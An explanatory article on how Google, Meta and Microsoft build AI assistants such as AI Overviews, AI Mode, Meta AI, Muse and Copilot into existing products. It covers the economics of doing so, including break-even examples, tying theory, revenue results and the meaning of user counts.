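# How large platforms build AI assistants into existing products, and what this changes

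## What it means to embed an AI assistant in an existing product

A generative AI assistant is a program that replies to requests in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Most people first encountered these assistants as standalone websites or apps, the best known being OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple have since also put assistants inside the search engines, messaging apps, office programs, browsers and phones that people already used.

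An *incumbent platform* is a company whose existing product already has a very large user base. One example is Meta, whose messaging app WhatsApp has three billion users by its own count. An *embedded assistant* is one that a company places inside a product people already use for something else, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp. A *standalone assistant*, such as ChatGPT, is one that people must choose to open as its own app or website. The *default* is whatever a user gets without choosing anything. For example, someone in the United States who types a question into Google will often see a generated answer above the links without asking for one.

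"Embedded" and "standalone" describe how a person reaches an assistant, and many assistants are both. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes Meta AI as both a standalone web app and a feature of Facebook, WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. It distinguishes Meta AI from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot because Meta AI belongs to an existing family of apps. This distinction holds for ChatGPT but not for Gemini or Copilot, since Google and Microsoft also build their assistants into their own products.

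### Four forms of embedding

Users have to do the least when the assistant's answer is inserted into a page they have already opened. The main example is Google's AI Overviews, which are generated texts on the search results page, usually above the ordinary links. The user only has to type a query as before. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) contrast this with chatbots, which people choose to use, and warn that many readers of an AI Overview may not realise that a machine wrote it.

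When an assistant is a mode or button beside the existing function, users open it with one deliberate tap. AI Mode is a tab in Google Search that opens a conversation, where users get generated answers and can ask follow-up questions. The search bar in WhatsApp is now labeled "Ask Meta AI or Search", according to WhatsApp's page about the assistant. In Word, Microsoft's Copilot is a button that opens a pane next to the document.

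Users can ignore such a button, but they often cannot remove it. When a reporter for Fortune (2024) asked Meta AI how to search Facebook without it, the chatbot replied that it could not be turned off in that part of the app. A Meta spokesperson said people could still "search how you normally would". Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, also found no way to hide or disable Meta AI in WhatsApp.

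At Google, the inserted answer and the separate mode are becoming less distinct, and users can now reach AI Mode without selecting its tab. Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced in May 2026 that users could ask a follow-up question from inside an AI Overview and continue in an AI Mode conversation that keeps the context. In August, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reported that some AI Overviews on desktop now opened at full length, with an "Ask anything" box leading to AI Mode. Previously, that box had appeared only after a click on "Show more". Google had not announced the change.

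An assistant built into an operating system or browser sits beneath the apps or web pages. On many Android phones, holding the power button opens Gemini over whatever is on the screen. Siri has had the equivalent place on the iPhone since 2011. Google has also put Gemini into its Chrome browser, and in January 2026 it added Auto Browse, which can carry out steps on web pages for the user. The model behind an assistant may come from a different company than the one whose assistant people see. On Google's *Q4 earnings call* in early 2026, chief executive Pichai told investors that Google was working with Apple on the next generation of Apple's foundation models, using Gemini technology.

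The most recent form is an agent that acts across the user's apps. In its guidance for website owners, Google defines agents as autonomous systems that perform tasks for people, such as making a reservation. Some work within a single product, such as Google's "information agents" in Search, which monitor the web in the background and send an update when they find, for example, an apartment that fits the user's requirements. Meta's agent, Muse, works across more than one product.

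According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each person's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, in effect a private computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser. The user connects services such as e-mail and sets what Muse may do with each one, for instance read messages but not send them. Muse can then open websites, fill in forms and keep working after the user closes the app. A separate program on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and the user must approve sensitive steps such as a purchase. Muse can pay with a single-use card number from Link, a digital wallet by the payments company Stripe. This account is Meta's own and includes little about how well the safeguards work in practice.

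Muse runs in one place, but people can reach it through its own app or through Meta's existing apps. It launched in the US as an iPhone and Android app and a website, muse.ai. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026) noted the same day that people could message it through WhatsApp instead. In late November Meta brought it to Instagram's direct messages in the US, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore. Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Meta переносить Muse безпосередньо в особисті повідомлення в Instagram* (2026), says those conversations also appear as an extra chat in the Muse app. Bell's *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* (2026) reported that Instagram also began prompting people to have Muse sort their saved posts.

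Meta uses the name "Muse" for both an agent and a series of language models. The agent is a different product from Meta AI, the company's older assistant. It launched on one of the Muse models, Muse Spark, which had powered the Meta AI app since April, as iPhone in Canada's *Meta Launches Muse Spark AI* (2026) reported.

### How Google produces an AI Overview

When someone searches for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's guidance, Google's systems have to determine whether to show a generated answer. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that the answer should add something to the ordinary results and that Google should have high confidence in its quality. The company tries to keep AI Overviews away from highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. It may leave them out for breaking news, and it limits them on subjects where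 the web has little good material. Google must make some of these judgements after examining some pages, because it can't assess the quality of a response or the supply of good pages before then.

Google does not publish its thresholds for showing AI Overviews, so outsiders must infer them. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026, each in a fresh browser with no history. An AI Overview appeared on 13.7% of them. This share, called the trigger rate, was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. The overall rate may well be too low for everyday searches, because trending searches lean towards current events, where Google limits AI Overviews.

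For the lawn search, Google then retrieves pages from the same search index that supplies the ordinary links. The model generates several related searches and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. These might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google's ranking systems select relevant and up-to-date pages from the results. A page is eligible only if it is in the index, Google is allowed to show an extract from it, and its site is included in Google's generative search features.

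A customised version of Gemini then writes the answer from the retrieved pages. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation or grounding, the model uses documents supplied to it as well as what it learned in training. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, a Google engineer describes an AI Overview as a normal search with a few fan-out queries. The old retrieval and ranking systems run as usual, and the AI is added on top of them. AI Mode also draws on search, but through its own newer and larger platform. It uses earlier questions as context and generates answers for far more searches.

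Finally, Google attaches links to pages that support the text. It has kept changing how these links look, and Gangwar (2026), in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*, reported in October that more of them would appear within the answer. Although Google describes AI Overviews as "backed up by top web results", Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear anywhere in the first page of results for the same search. Query fan-out probably explains part of this, since a page that ranks well for herbicides may not rank well for the original question about the lawn.

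### What happens to a message to Meta AI in WhatsApp

The user decides whether to call on Meta AI, whereas Google's systems decide whether to show an AI Overview. A person can open a chat with the assistant, type a question into the search bar, or write "@Meta AI" in a group. According to WhatsApp, neither it nor Meta can start the exchange. The message goes to Meta, where a language model generates a reply that appears in the chat like any other message.

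Web pages play a smaller part in chats with Meta AI than in Google's AI Overviews, which always come with links because Google builds them from search results. Meta AI includes links only occasionally, since a model can answer many questions from its training alone. When WhatsApp opened its search bar to Meta AI, it mentioned outside search providers only for sports, entertainment and current events. Search Engine Land's *Meta AI adds Google Search results* described a link beneath the answer that opens the web page inside Meta's app.

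The two also differ in what the company can see. Google has always received what people type into its search box, so an AI Overview changes little here. WhatsApp's personal messages are end-to-end encrypted, which means that only the people in a chat can read them. Meta does receive any message that someone sends to Meta AI, including in a group chat, but the rest of the conversation stays private.

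Meta has since tried to narrow that exception. WhatsApp can summarise a user's unread messages with a technology called Private Processing, which it says lets Meta AI work on them without WhatsApp or Meta being able to read them. In May 2026 it introduced an incognito mode for conversations with Meta AI, and Stuff (2026) reported that only the user would be able to read those conversations.

### Timeline

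- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT as a standalone website.
- 2023: Microsoft added a chat mode to its search engine, Bing, in February and later renamed it Copilot. In November it put Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for Word, Excel and its other office programs, on general sale to businesses.
- September 2023: Meta launched Meta AI. eSafety dates the release to April 2024, but that was a wider rollout, which took the assistant into the search bars of Meta's four main apps. By autumn 2024 WhatsApp was describing itself as "a year into" offering it.
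- May 2024: Google made AI Overviews a default in the US, which Reid (2024), in *Generative AI in Search*, announced on 14 May. Search Engine Land traces the feature to an opt-in trial a year earlier, followed in March 2024 by a test on users who had not signed up.
- 2025: Google offered AI Mode in March as an experiment that paying subscribers could switch on. Google's *AI in Search* opened it to everyone in the US in May, and the worldwide expansion followed in October, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.
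- May 2026: Google joined AI Overviews and AI Mode. PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 19 May and had followed Google's tests of it since December.
- September 2026: Meta launched Muse on the 8th. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had set out the idea of an agent working around the clock for each user in an essay on 10 August, which Osmonbekov (2026) covered.

In fourteen months, AI Mode went from an experiment that subscribers had to switch on to part of the standard search page. Google did not have to persuade anyone to install anything, and the people who used AI Mode remained Google's users. This raises two questions about embedded assistants. Who controls the user relationship, meaning the account, the screen, the stored history, the choice of supplier and the payment? And how quickly does AI reach people when a company can switch it on inside a product they already use?

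## Why large platforms do it

Google's search page was already very profitable before Google added generated answers. An AI answer costs more to produce than a list of links, because a language model has to generate new text. It may also earn less, since someone who has read the answer has less reason to click on an ad. The simplest explanation is that Google added them anyway to avoid losing searches to ChatGPT, because a search that earns less is still worth more to Google than one it loses.

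Google had some reason to worry about losing searches to AI. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified in the US government's case against Google that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the month before, for the first time. He attributed the fall to people using AI. Google replied that its searches were still growing overall, including those from Apple devices.

### The break-even point

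Google does not publish what it earns from a search or what an AI answer costs, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 ordinary searches bring in $50 from ads. With AI answers, the ads bring in $45 and the answers cost $5 to generate, which leaves $40. If no users would leave over a lack of AI answers, Google makes $10 less by adding them.

Now suppose that some users would switch to a rival assistant if Google offered only links. If they took 10% of searches with them, Google would still earn $45 without AI, more than the $40 it would earn with AI answers. If they took 30%, it would earn only $35 without AI, so offering AI answers would be more profitable. The break-even point is the ad revenue lost by offering AI answers plus their added cost, divided by the revenue from ordinary searches, or ($5 + $5) / $50 = 20%.

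| Illustrative case, per 1,000 searches | Ad revenue with AI | Added cost | Break-even share of searches that would otherwise leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $45 | $5 | 20% |
| Answers cost half as much | $45 | $2.50 | 15% |
| Ads earn as much as before | $50 | $5 | 10% |
| Long conversations with few ads | $30 | $10 | 60% |

This assumes that AI answers keep every user. If 10% of searches still went elsewhere, Google would be left with $36, and AI answers would pay off only if more than 28% of searches would have gone elsewhere without them.

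The case for acting early is stronger over several years than in a single year, because people who leave may not come back. Suppose that without AI Google would lose another 10% of its original searches each year. In the starting case, AI answers would cost Google $5 in the first year, make no difference in the second, and earn it $5 in the third and $10 in the fourth.

Searches also differ in value. Someone who asks why their lawn is full of weeds may be worth little to advertisers, but the same person might search for a herbicide a week later. If ChatGPT answered the first question well, they may go back to it for the herbicide too. Google therefore has a reason to answer questions that attract no ads.

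### What Google's results show

Google reports its search advertising under "Search & other". This revenue grew 17% year over year in the last quarter of 2025, 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026), and 17% in the second. Growth then dropped to 12% in the third quarter (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), when revenue was $63.35 billion, barely more than the second quarter's $63.27 billion (Southern, *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration*, 2026).

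Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, blamed the slowdown on "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode" during the earnings call, according to The Register's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) describes this as one of the reasons given. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the next day, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). Investors were not reacting to AI Mode alone, because they had also just learned that Alphabet had spent $51.4 billion on servers, networking equipment and data centres in three months.

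Schindler also told investors that most AI Mode searches are "incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them. If so, AI Mode can be worth having even though each search earns less. In the table, long conversations leave $20 per 1,000 searches after the added cost. If 600 of those searches are additional, the other 400 replace ordinary searches that would have earned $20. Google then breaks even without counting any users AI Mode keeps from leaving.

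The two statements are hard to reconcile, because an additional search cannot reduce revenue, however little it earns. If AI Mode is holding back revenue growth, some of its searches must be replacing ordinary ones that would have earned more. But Schindler may have meant only that revenue grew more slowly than the number of searches, which would be a much smaller problem.

According to Alphabet's quarterly filing, clicks on ads in Search and Google's other properties rose 8% and the average price of a click rose 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together, these increases match the revenue growth of about 12%. Over the first nine months, clicks rose 11% and the price also rose 4%, so the slowdown came from clicks. The figures cover ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play store as well as web search.

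These figures show that total clicks on Google's ads rose, which contradicts the claim in Landymore's *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (2026) that fewer people now click on them. Clicks *per search* may well have fallen, since Google says searches grew at their fastest rate in five years, but it did not give the rate. Landymore also points out that search ads fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, but this was mainly because revenue from Google Cloud, its computing rental business, doubled to $30.71 billion. More worrying for Google, the article cites a marketer who cut one client's monthly search advertising from $2,000 to $500 and moved the money to streaming services and Reddit. This is only one client, but advertisers who leave could hurt Google even if its users stay.

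None of these growth rates shows how AI affected revenue. Google credited retail advertising as well as Gemini for its second-quarter growth, according to Southern. In the same quarter, Pichai said that search use had reached a record during the football World Cup, an event that would have taken place without AI. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing Google's revenue with AI answers to what it would have been without them in the same months. Revenue could grow 17% and still be lower than it would have been with links alone. AI Mode could also slow growth to 12% and still leave revenue higher than if those users had left for ChatGPT.

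### Response costs and ads inside the answers

Google says its AI answers are getting cheaper to produce. In April 2026 Pichai said the cost of "core AI responses" had dropped by more than 30% since AI Overviews and AI Mode moved to the Gemini 3 model. In July he said an AI Mode response cost less than at any time since launch. Google did not disclose the starting cost for either comparison. Both claims are about the cost per response, so total spending can still rise if people ask more questions or if Google gives longer answers to more of them.

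AI Overviews and AI Mode seem to differ on revenue. Google began placing ads in AI Overviews in the US in October 2024. An ad can appear above, below or inside the answer, and Google chooses the ones inside based on both the user's search and the generated text. In 2025 Schindler repeatedly told investors that searches with AI Overviews earned about as much as those without. In a field experiment, clicks on ads held steady when AI Overviews appeared. AI Overviews may be close to the table row with a break-even point of 10%.

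AI Mode is probably closer to the bottom row. It shows users a conversation instead of the results page, where Google has spent two decades refining its ads. Questions in AI Mode are about three times longer than ordinary searches, according to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. An advertiser can learn more about what someone wants from a long question, but the person may ask it long before they are ready to buy. Rijo reported that Google extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries in the same week as its third-quarter results. Google had opened AI Mode to users around the world a year earlier, so many people used it without ads for much of that time. Its lower earnings could therefore be partly temporary.

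### The reasons to go on the offensive

If people ask Google more questions, it has more chances to show ads. Schindler described many AI Mode searches as "upper funnel", a marketing term for the stage before someone has decided what to buy. For example, a person planning a garden might discuss it with AI Mode for ten minutes before naming a product. Ordinary search ads mostly reach that person at the end. In early 2026 Google also began testing Direct Offers, which let retailers offer a discount inside AI Mode to someone who seems ready to buy.

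Subscriptions bring in money without ads. Pichai said the first quarter of 2026 was Google's strongest ever for consumer AI plans, mainly because of the Gemini app. Google had 350 million paid subscriptions in total, but most were for YouTube and the storage service Google One, so the total is a poor measure of how many people pay for AI.

A platform can also spread the cost of a model over several businesses. Google uses Gemini in Search, sells access to it through Google Cloud and includes it in its office software. A company that sells only an assistant has to recover the whole cost of its models from that assistant or licensing the models to others.

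Meta's stated reasons are more ambitious and harder to test. When Meta reported its results for the third quarter of 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said the company was moving towards "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone", according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). By this he means very capable AI that works for each individual. He named the launches of the agent Muse and the model Muse Wonder as milestones and added that "our investments are paying off".

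Meta's revenue growth of 26%, to $64.6 billion, can't show that Muse is profitable, because nearly all of that revenue comes from advertising and Muse had been available for only a few weeks, in two countries. Meta's expenses rose by 68%, partly because of a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement. Without that charge, they would have risen by about 36%, still faster than revenue.

A year earlier, Zuckerberg had justified the same spending more cautiously, telling investors that if major advances in AI took longer than hoped, Meta could use its extra computers to improve its recommendations and ads, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*. Meta can afford to bet on an assistant partly because the hardware has another use. The assistant can also help the ad business directly, since Meta uses people's conversations with it to choose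 which ads they see.

### Bundling Copilot into Microsoft 365

Microsoft's customers already pay for its office software, so the company can charge for an assistant by raising the subscription price. It first sold Copilot for Word and Excel to households as a separate product, Copilot Pro, for $20 a month. It then added Copilot to the Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans and raised their prices, starting in Australia in October 2024 and in the US in January 2025.

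In Australia, the annual price of the Personal plan rose 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and that of the Family plan rose 29%, from A$139 to A$179. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over how it had announced the increases to about 2.7 million subscribers. According to the regulator, Microsoft's messages said subscribers could either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but the ACCC alleged that subscribers could find it only by starting to cancel.

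In November 2025 Microsoft apologised to Australian subscribers, said it could have been clearer and offered refunds to people who switched to a Classic plan. The ACCC had asked the Federal Court for penalties and compensation for customers, alleging that Microsoft had misled people. It did not allege harm to rival assistants, so the case does not test whether bundling Copilot was anticompetitive.

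Microsoft's case shows how much a default can be worth. If all 2.7 million subscribers had stayed and paid the increase, Microsoft would have collected between A$108 million and A$135 million more a year. That is an upper limit, because some cancelled or found the Classic plan. If Microsoft had instead offered Copilot as an optional extra at the same price, and one in ten subscribers had chosen it, it would have collected a tenth of that upper limit.

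Bundling can raise revenue even when customers know all the options and no rival loses anything. *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (Adams and Yellen, 1976) explains this by differences in what customers value. Suppose one household would pay $100 for office programs and $20 for an assistant, while another would pay $80 and $40. Sold separately, the programs bring in at most $160 and the assistant at most $40, for a total of $200. But both households would pay $120 for the two together, which brings in $240.

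### How tying can exclude rivals

Tying means supplying a needed product only to people who also accept a second product or deal. Economists associated with the University of Chicago long doubted that a monopolist could gain by using tying against competitors. They argued that if people badly need a company's main product, the company can already charge them a high price. Making them take an inferior assistant as well only reduces what they are willing to pay. In later models, this argument fails under some conditions.

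For example, suppose a platform has a monopoly on phone software that is worth $10 to each user and costs nothing to supply. The platform's assistant is worth $5 to each user, a rival's is worth $6, and each assistant costs $3 per user to run. Each user wants only one assistant. If the platform sells its two products separately, it charges $10 for the phone software. It can cut the price of its assistant to $3, which would leave the user $2 better off, but the rival can offer the same $2 gain by charging $4 for its better assistant. The rival then wins the user and makes $1 per user, while the platform makes $10 per user from the phone software.

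**Deterring entry.** In *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990), Whinston examined what happens when the platform sells only the package. Users can buy either the package or the rival's assistant alone, which in this model is useful without the phone software. The rival can cut its price to its cost of $3, which leaves the user $3 better off. To match that, the platform has to sell a package worth $15 for $12, and it makes $9 after the cost of the assistant. Tying has cost it $1, as the Chicago argument predicts.

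The result changes if the rival has not entered yet. Suppose launching an assistant costs $0.50 per user. A rival that expects the platform to charge $12 for the package would sell nothing if it entered, so it stays out. The platform can then charge the full $15 and make $12, instead of the $10 it would make by selling the products separately.

Tying an assistant to an existing product deters rivals only if the platform cannot easily undo the tie. Once a rival had entered, the platform would earn more by separating the products, so a rival that knew this would enter. An assistant built deeply into a phone's software therefore deters rivals more than one the company can detach with an update. Whinston's argument also fits future rivals better than ChatGPT, which was already on the market when the large platforms launched their assistants.

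**Platforms may do it to protect their original monopoly.** *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) considers a second product that people can use only with the first. If the first product is phone software and the second is an assistant, the platform should normally welcome a better assistant from another company, because it makes phones more useful and lets the platform charge more for its software. But that company may later replace the phone software too.

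Suppose the rival would make $1 per user from its assistant in the first year, and $3 in the second by selling it together with its own phone software. Developing both products costs $3.50, so the rival goes ahead because it would earn $4. If the platform ties its own assistant to its phone software in the first year, the rival loses the first $1. The remaining $3 doesn't cover its costs, so it never builds the phone software. The platform keeps its monopoly, and therefore gains from the tie even if its assistant never makes any money.

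Carlton and Waldman had in mind Microsoft's campaign against the Netscape browser in the 1990s. Microsoft feared that browsers would become a place to run programs, which would make Windows less important. Assistants pose a similar threat to search engines and browsers. ChatGPT started as a chatbot, and OpenAI later added web search and released a browser. But Carlton and Waldman's model depends on the rival needing its early income to finance the next product. OpenAI has raised many billions of dollars from investors, so losing some early users might not stop it.

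**Free products.** Most assistants have a free version, so a platform cannot win users by undercutting a rival's price. Choi and Jeon (2021), in *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Nonnegative Price Constraints*, showed that this limit on price gives the platform another reason to tie. In a version of the example where assistants cost nothing to run and each user brings in $3 from ads, both companies would like to pay people to use their assistants. They can't, perhaps because people would sign up for the money and never use them. Since both assistants are free, users choose the rival's, which is better. The rival makes $3 and the platform makes $10.

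Now the platform sells only the package and lowers its price to $9. The user gets $15 of value for $9, so they are $6 better off, the same as with the rival's assistant alone. If the price is just below $9, the user chooses the package, and the platform makes almost $12 from the package and $3 of ads combined. The platform has used the discount on its phone software to pay people to use its assistant, which it couldn't do directly. Users are no worse off, but they end up with an assistant worth $1 less than the rival's.

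This result depends on prices not falling below zero. If the rival could pay people $3 to use its assistant, the platform would have to cut the price of the package to $6 and would make only $9. Unlike Whinston's explanation, Choi and Jeon's does not require keeping anyone out of the market in advance, so it better fits the competition between existing assistants. But it assumes that people who take the package stop using the rival's assistant. In practice, someone with Gemini on their phone can still open ChatGPT for free, so the gain from tying depends on how many people use only the assistant they already have.

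### The case for integration

An assistant may also be better because it is part of another product. Copilot can work on the document already open in Word. Gemini can answer a question about whatever is on the phone's screen, so the user does not have to copy anything into another app. Google can draw on a search index it maintains anyway. A business that already uses Microsoft 365 needs no new supplier or contract to adopt Copilot.

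In the phone example, if integration raises the value of the platform's assistant from $5 to $7, it becomes better than the rival's, and users gain by switching to it. The rival loses its customers in this case too, so a regulator can't tell from a fall in the rival's market share whether the platform excluded it or built a better product.

A more useful test is whether the rival could provide the same benefit if it had the same access. If its assistant would be worth $8 with permission to read the screen, users lose $1 of value when the platform refuses that permission. The platform may still have a good reason to refuse, since an assistant that can read everything on a phone is a serious risk to privacy and security. The dispute is then about whether safe access is possible and what it would cost, rather than whether integration is useful.

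Another argument for integration is that it can lower prices. In 1838 the French economist Cournot found that two monopolists selling products that people use together charge more in total than one company selling both, because neither considers how its high price reduces the other's sales. This matters for paid products such as Microsoft 365, but much less for free ones.

### When an assistant lowers the platform's own profit

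The break-even example resembles an earlier comparison in Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), between a monopolist and a newcomer considering the same invention. The newcomer gains all the profit from it, while the monopolist mostly replaces profit it already had and so has less reason to invent. Arrow assumed that nobody else could enter the monopolist's market. Google would be in this position if no users were ready to leave, and it would then lose $10 per 1,000 searches by adding AI.

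*Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) allows a newcomer to enter the market and reaches the opposite conclusion. Two competing firms usually make less profit together than one monopolist, so the monopolist will pay more to prevent competition than the newcomer will pay to create it. But in this model the monopolist can buy a patent that keeps the newcomer out, and no such patent exists for chatbots. Google can keep some of its users by adding AI answers, but it cannot remove ChatGPT from the market.

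*Search Quality and Revenue Cannibalization by Competing Search Engines* (Taylor, 2013) models search more directly. Better unpaid results attract users but also draw clicks away from the ads beside them. A search engine can therefore earn more by keeping its results worse than they could be, even when improving them costs nothing. This incentive is stronger when users are loyal to one engine, because the engine gains less by improving. An AI answer is an extreme case of a good unpaid result, so the model suggests that Google had little reason to offer one until its users had an alternative. However, the model leaves out ads inside the answer and subscription income, which both reduce the conflict between good answers and revenue.

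Subscriptions may replace ad revenue rather than add to it. Prasad, Mahajan and Bronnenberg (2003), in *Advertising versus pay-per-view in electronic media*, modelled a media company whose audience differs in how much it would pay to avoid ads. They found that the company generally does best by offering a choice of plans, where people who pay more see fewer ads. The price is hard to set because some users bring in more ad revenue than others. Suppose one user brings in $100 a year from ads and another brings in $20, and the platform offers an ad-free assistant for $60 a year. It gains $40 if the second user subscribes but loses $40 if the first one does. Advertisers pay most to reach people with money to spend, who are also the most likely to be able to afford a subscription.

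Google's paid AI plans avoid much of this conflict because they mainly sell stronger models and higher usage limits. Subscribers can still see ads in ordinary search. OpenAI started with subscriptions, but in early 2026 it began testing ads in the US for people on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. It now competes with Google for advertisers as well as users.

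## How fast embedded AI reaches people, and what user counts measure

Fourteen months after Google made AI Overviews a default in the US, they had more than 2 billion monthly users in over 200 countries and territories, according to Google's *Q2 earnings call* of July 2025. By May 2026 they had more than 2.5 billion. Monthly active users are the people who use a product at least once in a month, and each company decides what counts as use.

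The Gemini app, Google's separate assistant, had 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and passed a billion in the autumn of 2026. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the number of users grew 54% in the year to October but only about 5% in the last three months.

| Date | AI Overviews (monthly) | AI Mode (monthly) | Gemini app (monthly) | ChatGPT (weekly) |
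|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | over 2 billion | over 100 million | over 450 million | over 700 million |
| February 2026 | – | – | 750 million | over 900 million |
| May 2026 | over 2.5 billion | over 1 billion | over 900 million | – |
| July 2026 | – | over 1 billion | 950 million | over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | – | – | over 1 billion | 1.2 billion |

Google has given two starting dates for AI Mode's growth to a billion monthly users. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, said in May that AI Mode had got there "in just a year", counting from its opening to everyone in the US. In July Pichai counted from the worldwide expansion in October 2025 instead, as did The Decoder's *Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026). Both can be true, because the figure covers everyone who used AI Mode in one recent month, wherever they live. AI Mode had passed a billion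 by 19 May 2026, about a year after the US opening and seven months after the worldwide one. Most of the growth came after July 2025, when AI Mode had just over 100 million users and was available only in the US and India.

Later user counts for AI Mode will be harder to interpret, because asking a follow-up question in an AI Overview now also takes people to AI Mode. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describes AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search as becoming one product. If that happens, separate user counts for each would mean very little.

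Meta publishes less about Meta AI. Zuckerberg told shareholders in May 2025 that it had a billion monthly users across Meta's apps, but that figure is now a year and a half old. More recent data come from Similarweb, which estimates web and app traffic. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports Similarweb's estimate that Meta AI's monthly app users in the US grew 435% in a year. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) attributes growth like this to Meta putting the assistant inside apps that people already had. But the 435% figure seems to be for the separate Meta AI app, which people have to install and which Meta only released in April 2025. It is therefore weak evidence about how many people use Meta AI in WhatsApp.

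### Comparing these numbers with ChatGPT's

OpenAI counts ChatGPT's users by the week. ChatGPT had more than a billion by the end of July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and OpenAI announced 1.2 billion in September. *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, gave the same number on 2 November and put the gain at 200 million in two months. In early December OpenAI still reported "more than 1.2 billion", along with over 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Either growth has slowed since September or OpenAI has not updated the round number.

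A weekly count leaves out many people whom a monthly count includes. Suppose 600 million people use an assistant every week and another 400 million use it once a month. Its monthly count is a billion, but only about 690 million people use it in any given week. ChatGPT's monthly count can't be lower than its weekly one, so ChatGPT has more users than the Gemini app whether both are counted weekly or monthly, but these figures don't show how many more.

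The same person can also be counted more than once. According to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, the company counts separate logins, plus browser cookies for people who have not logged in, so someone with a work account and a private account counts as two users. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and nobody outside the company has a good estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents. Google's three counts also overlap, so adding them would count many people two or three times.

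By any of these measures the growth is unusually fast. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion. AFP reports six, but Facebook announced its first billion in October 2012, more than eight years after it launched, and it was counting monthly users. AI Overviews reached 2 billion users in fourteen months, but that isn't really an adoption record, because people didn't have to choose to use the feature.

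### Why a monthly count reveals little about AI Overviews

Google decides when an AI Overview appears, and it now shows them much more often. Similarweb found them on 43% of US searches in its 2026 report, up from about 15% a year earlier. In July, Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) cited both this figure and one of 48% from Semrush, which also tracks search results.

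The rise has not been steady, and different trackers' figures often differ. Semrush measured a trigger rate of 6% in January 2025 and 20% in April, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2025). Its figure reached 25% in July and fell to 16% by November, according to statistics collected by SQ Magazine. BrightEdge, another tracking company, measured 31% in February 2025, when Semrush's figure was below 8%.

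Much of the disagreement probably comes from which searches each company checks. Semrush looked up more than 10 million search terms, and people search for nearly 60% of those at most 100 times a month. Counting terms is different from counting searches, because far more people type "weather" than "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Xu and colleagues' 14% rate came from trending searches, which lean towards news. I think 43% is a reasonable estimate for ordinary US searches, but I wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were ten points higher or lower.

 

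With a trigger rate this high, almost everyone who uses Google becomes a user of AI Overviews. If a share *r* of searches shows an AI Overview, the chance that a person makes *n* searches without seeing one is (1 − *r*)^*n*. At a rate of 40%, someone who makes 20 searches a month has about a 0.004% chance (0.6^20) of seeing none.

| Searches in a month | Chance of seeing no AI Overview at a 15% trigger rate | At a 40% trigger rate |
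|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 8% |
| 20 | 4% | 0.004% |

Once most people see at least one AI Overview a month, showing them more barely changes the monthly user count. When the share of searches that trigger an AI Overview rises from 15% to 43%, a person who makes 20 searches a month sees about nine instead of three, but they were almost certainly in the count already.

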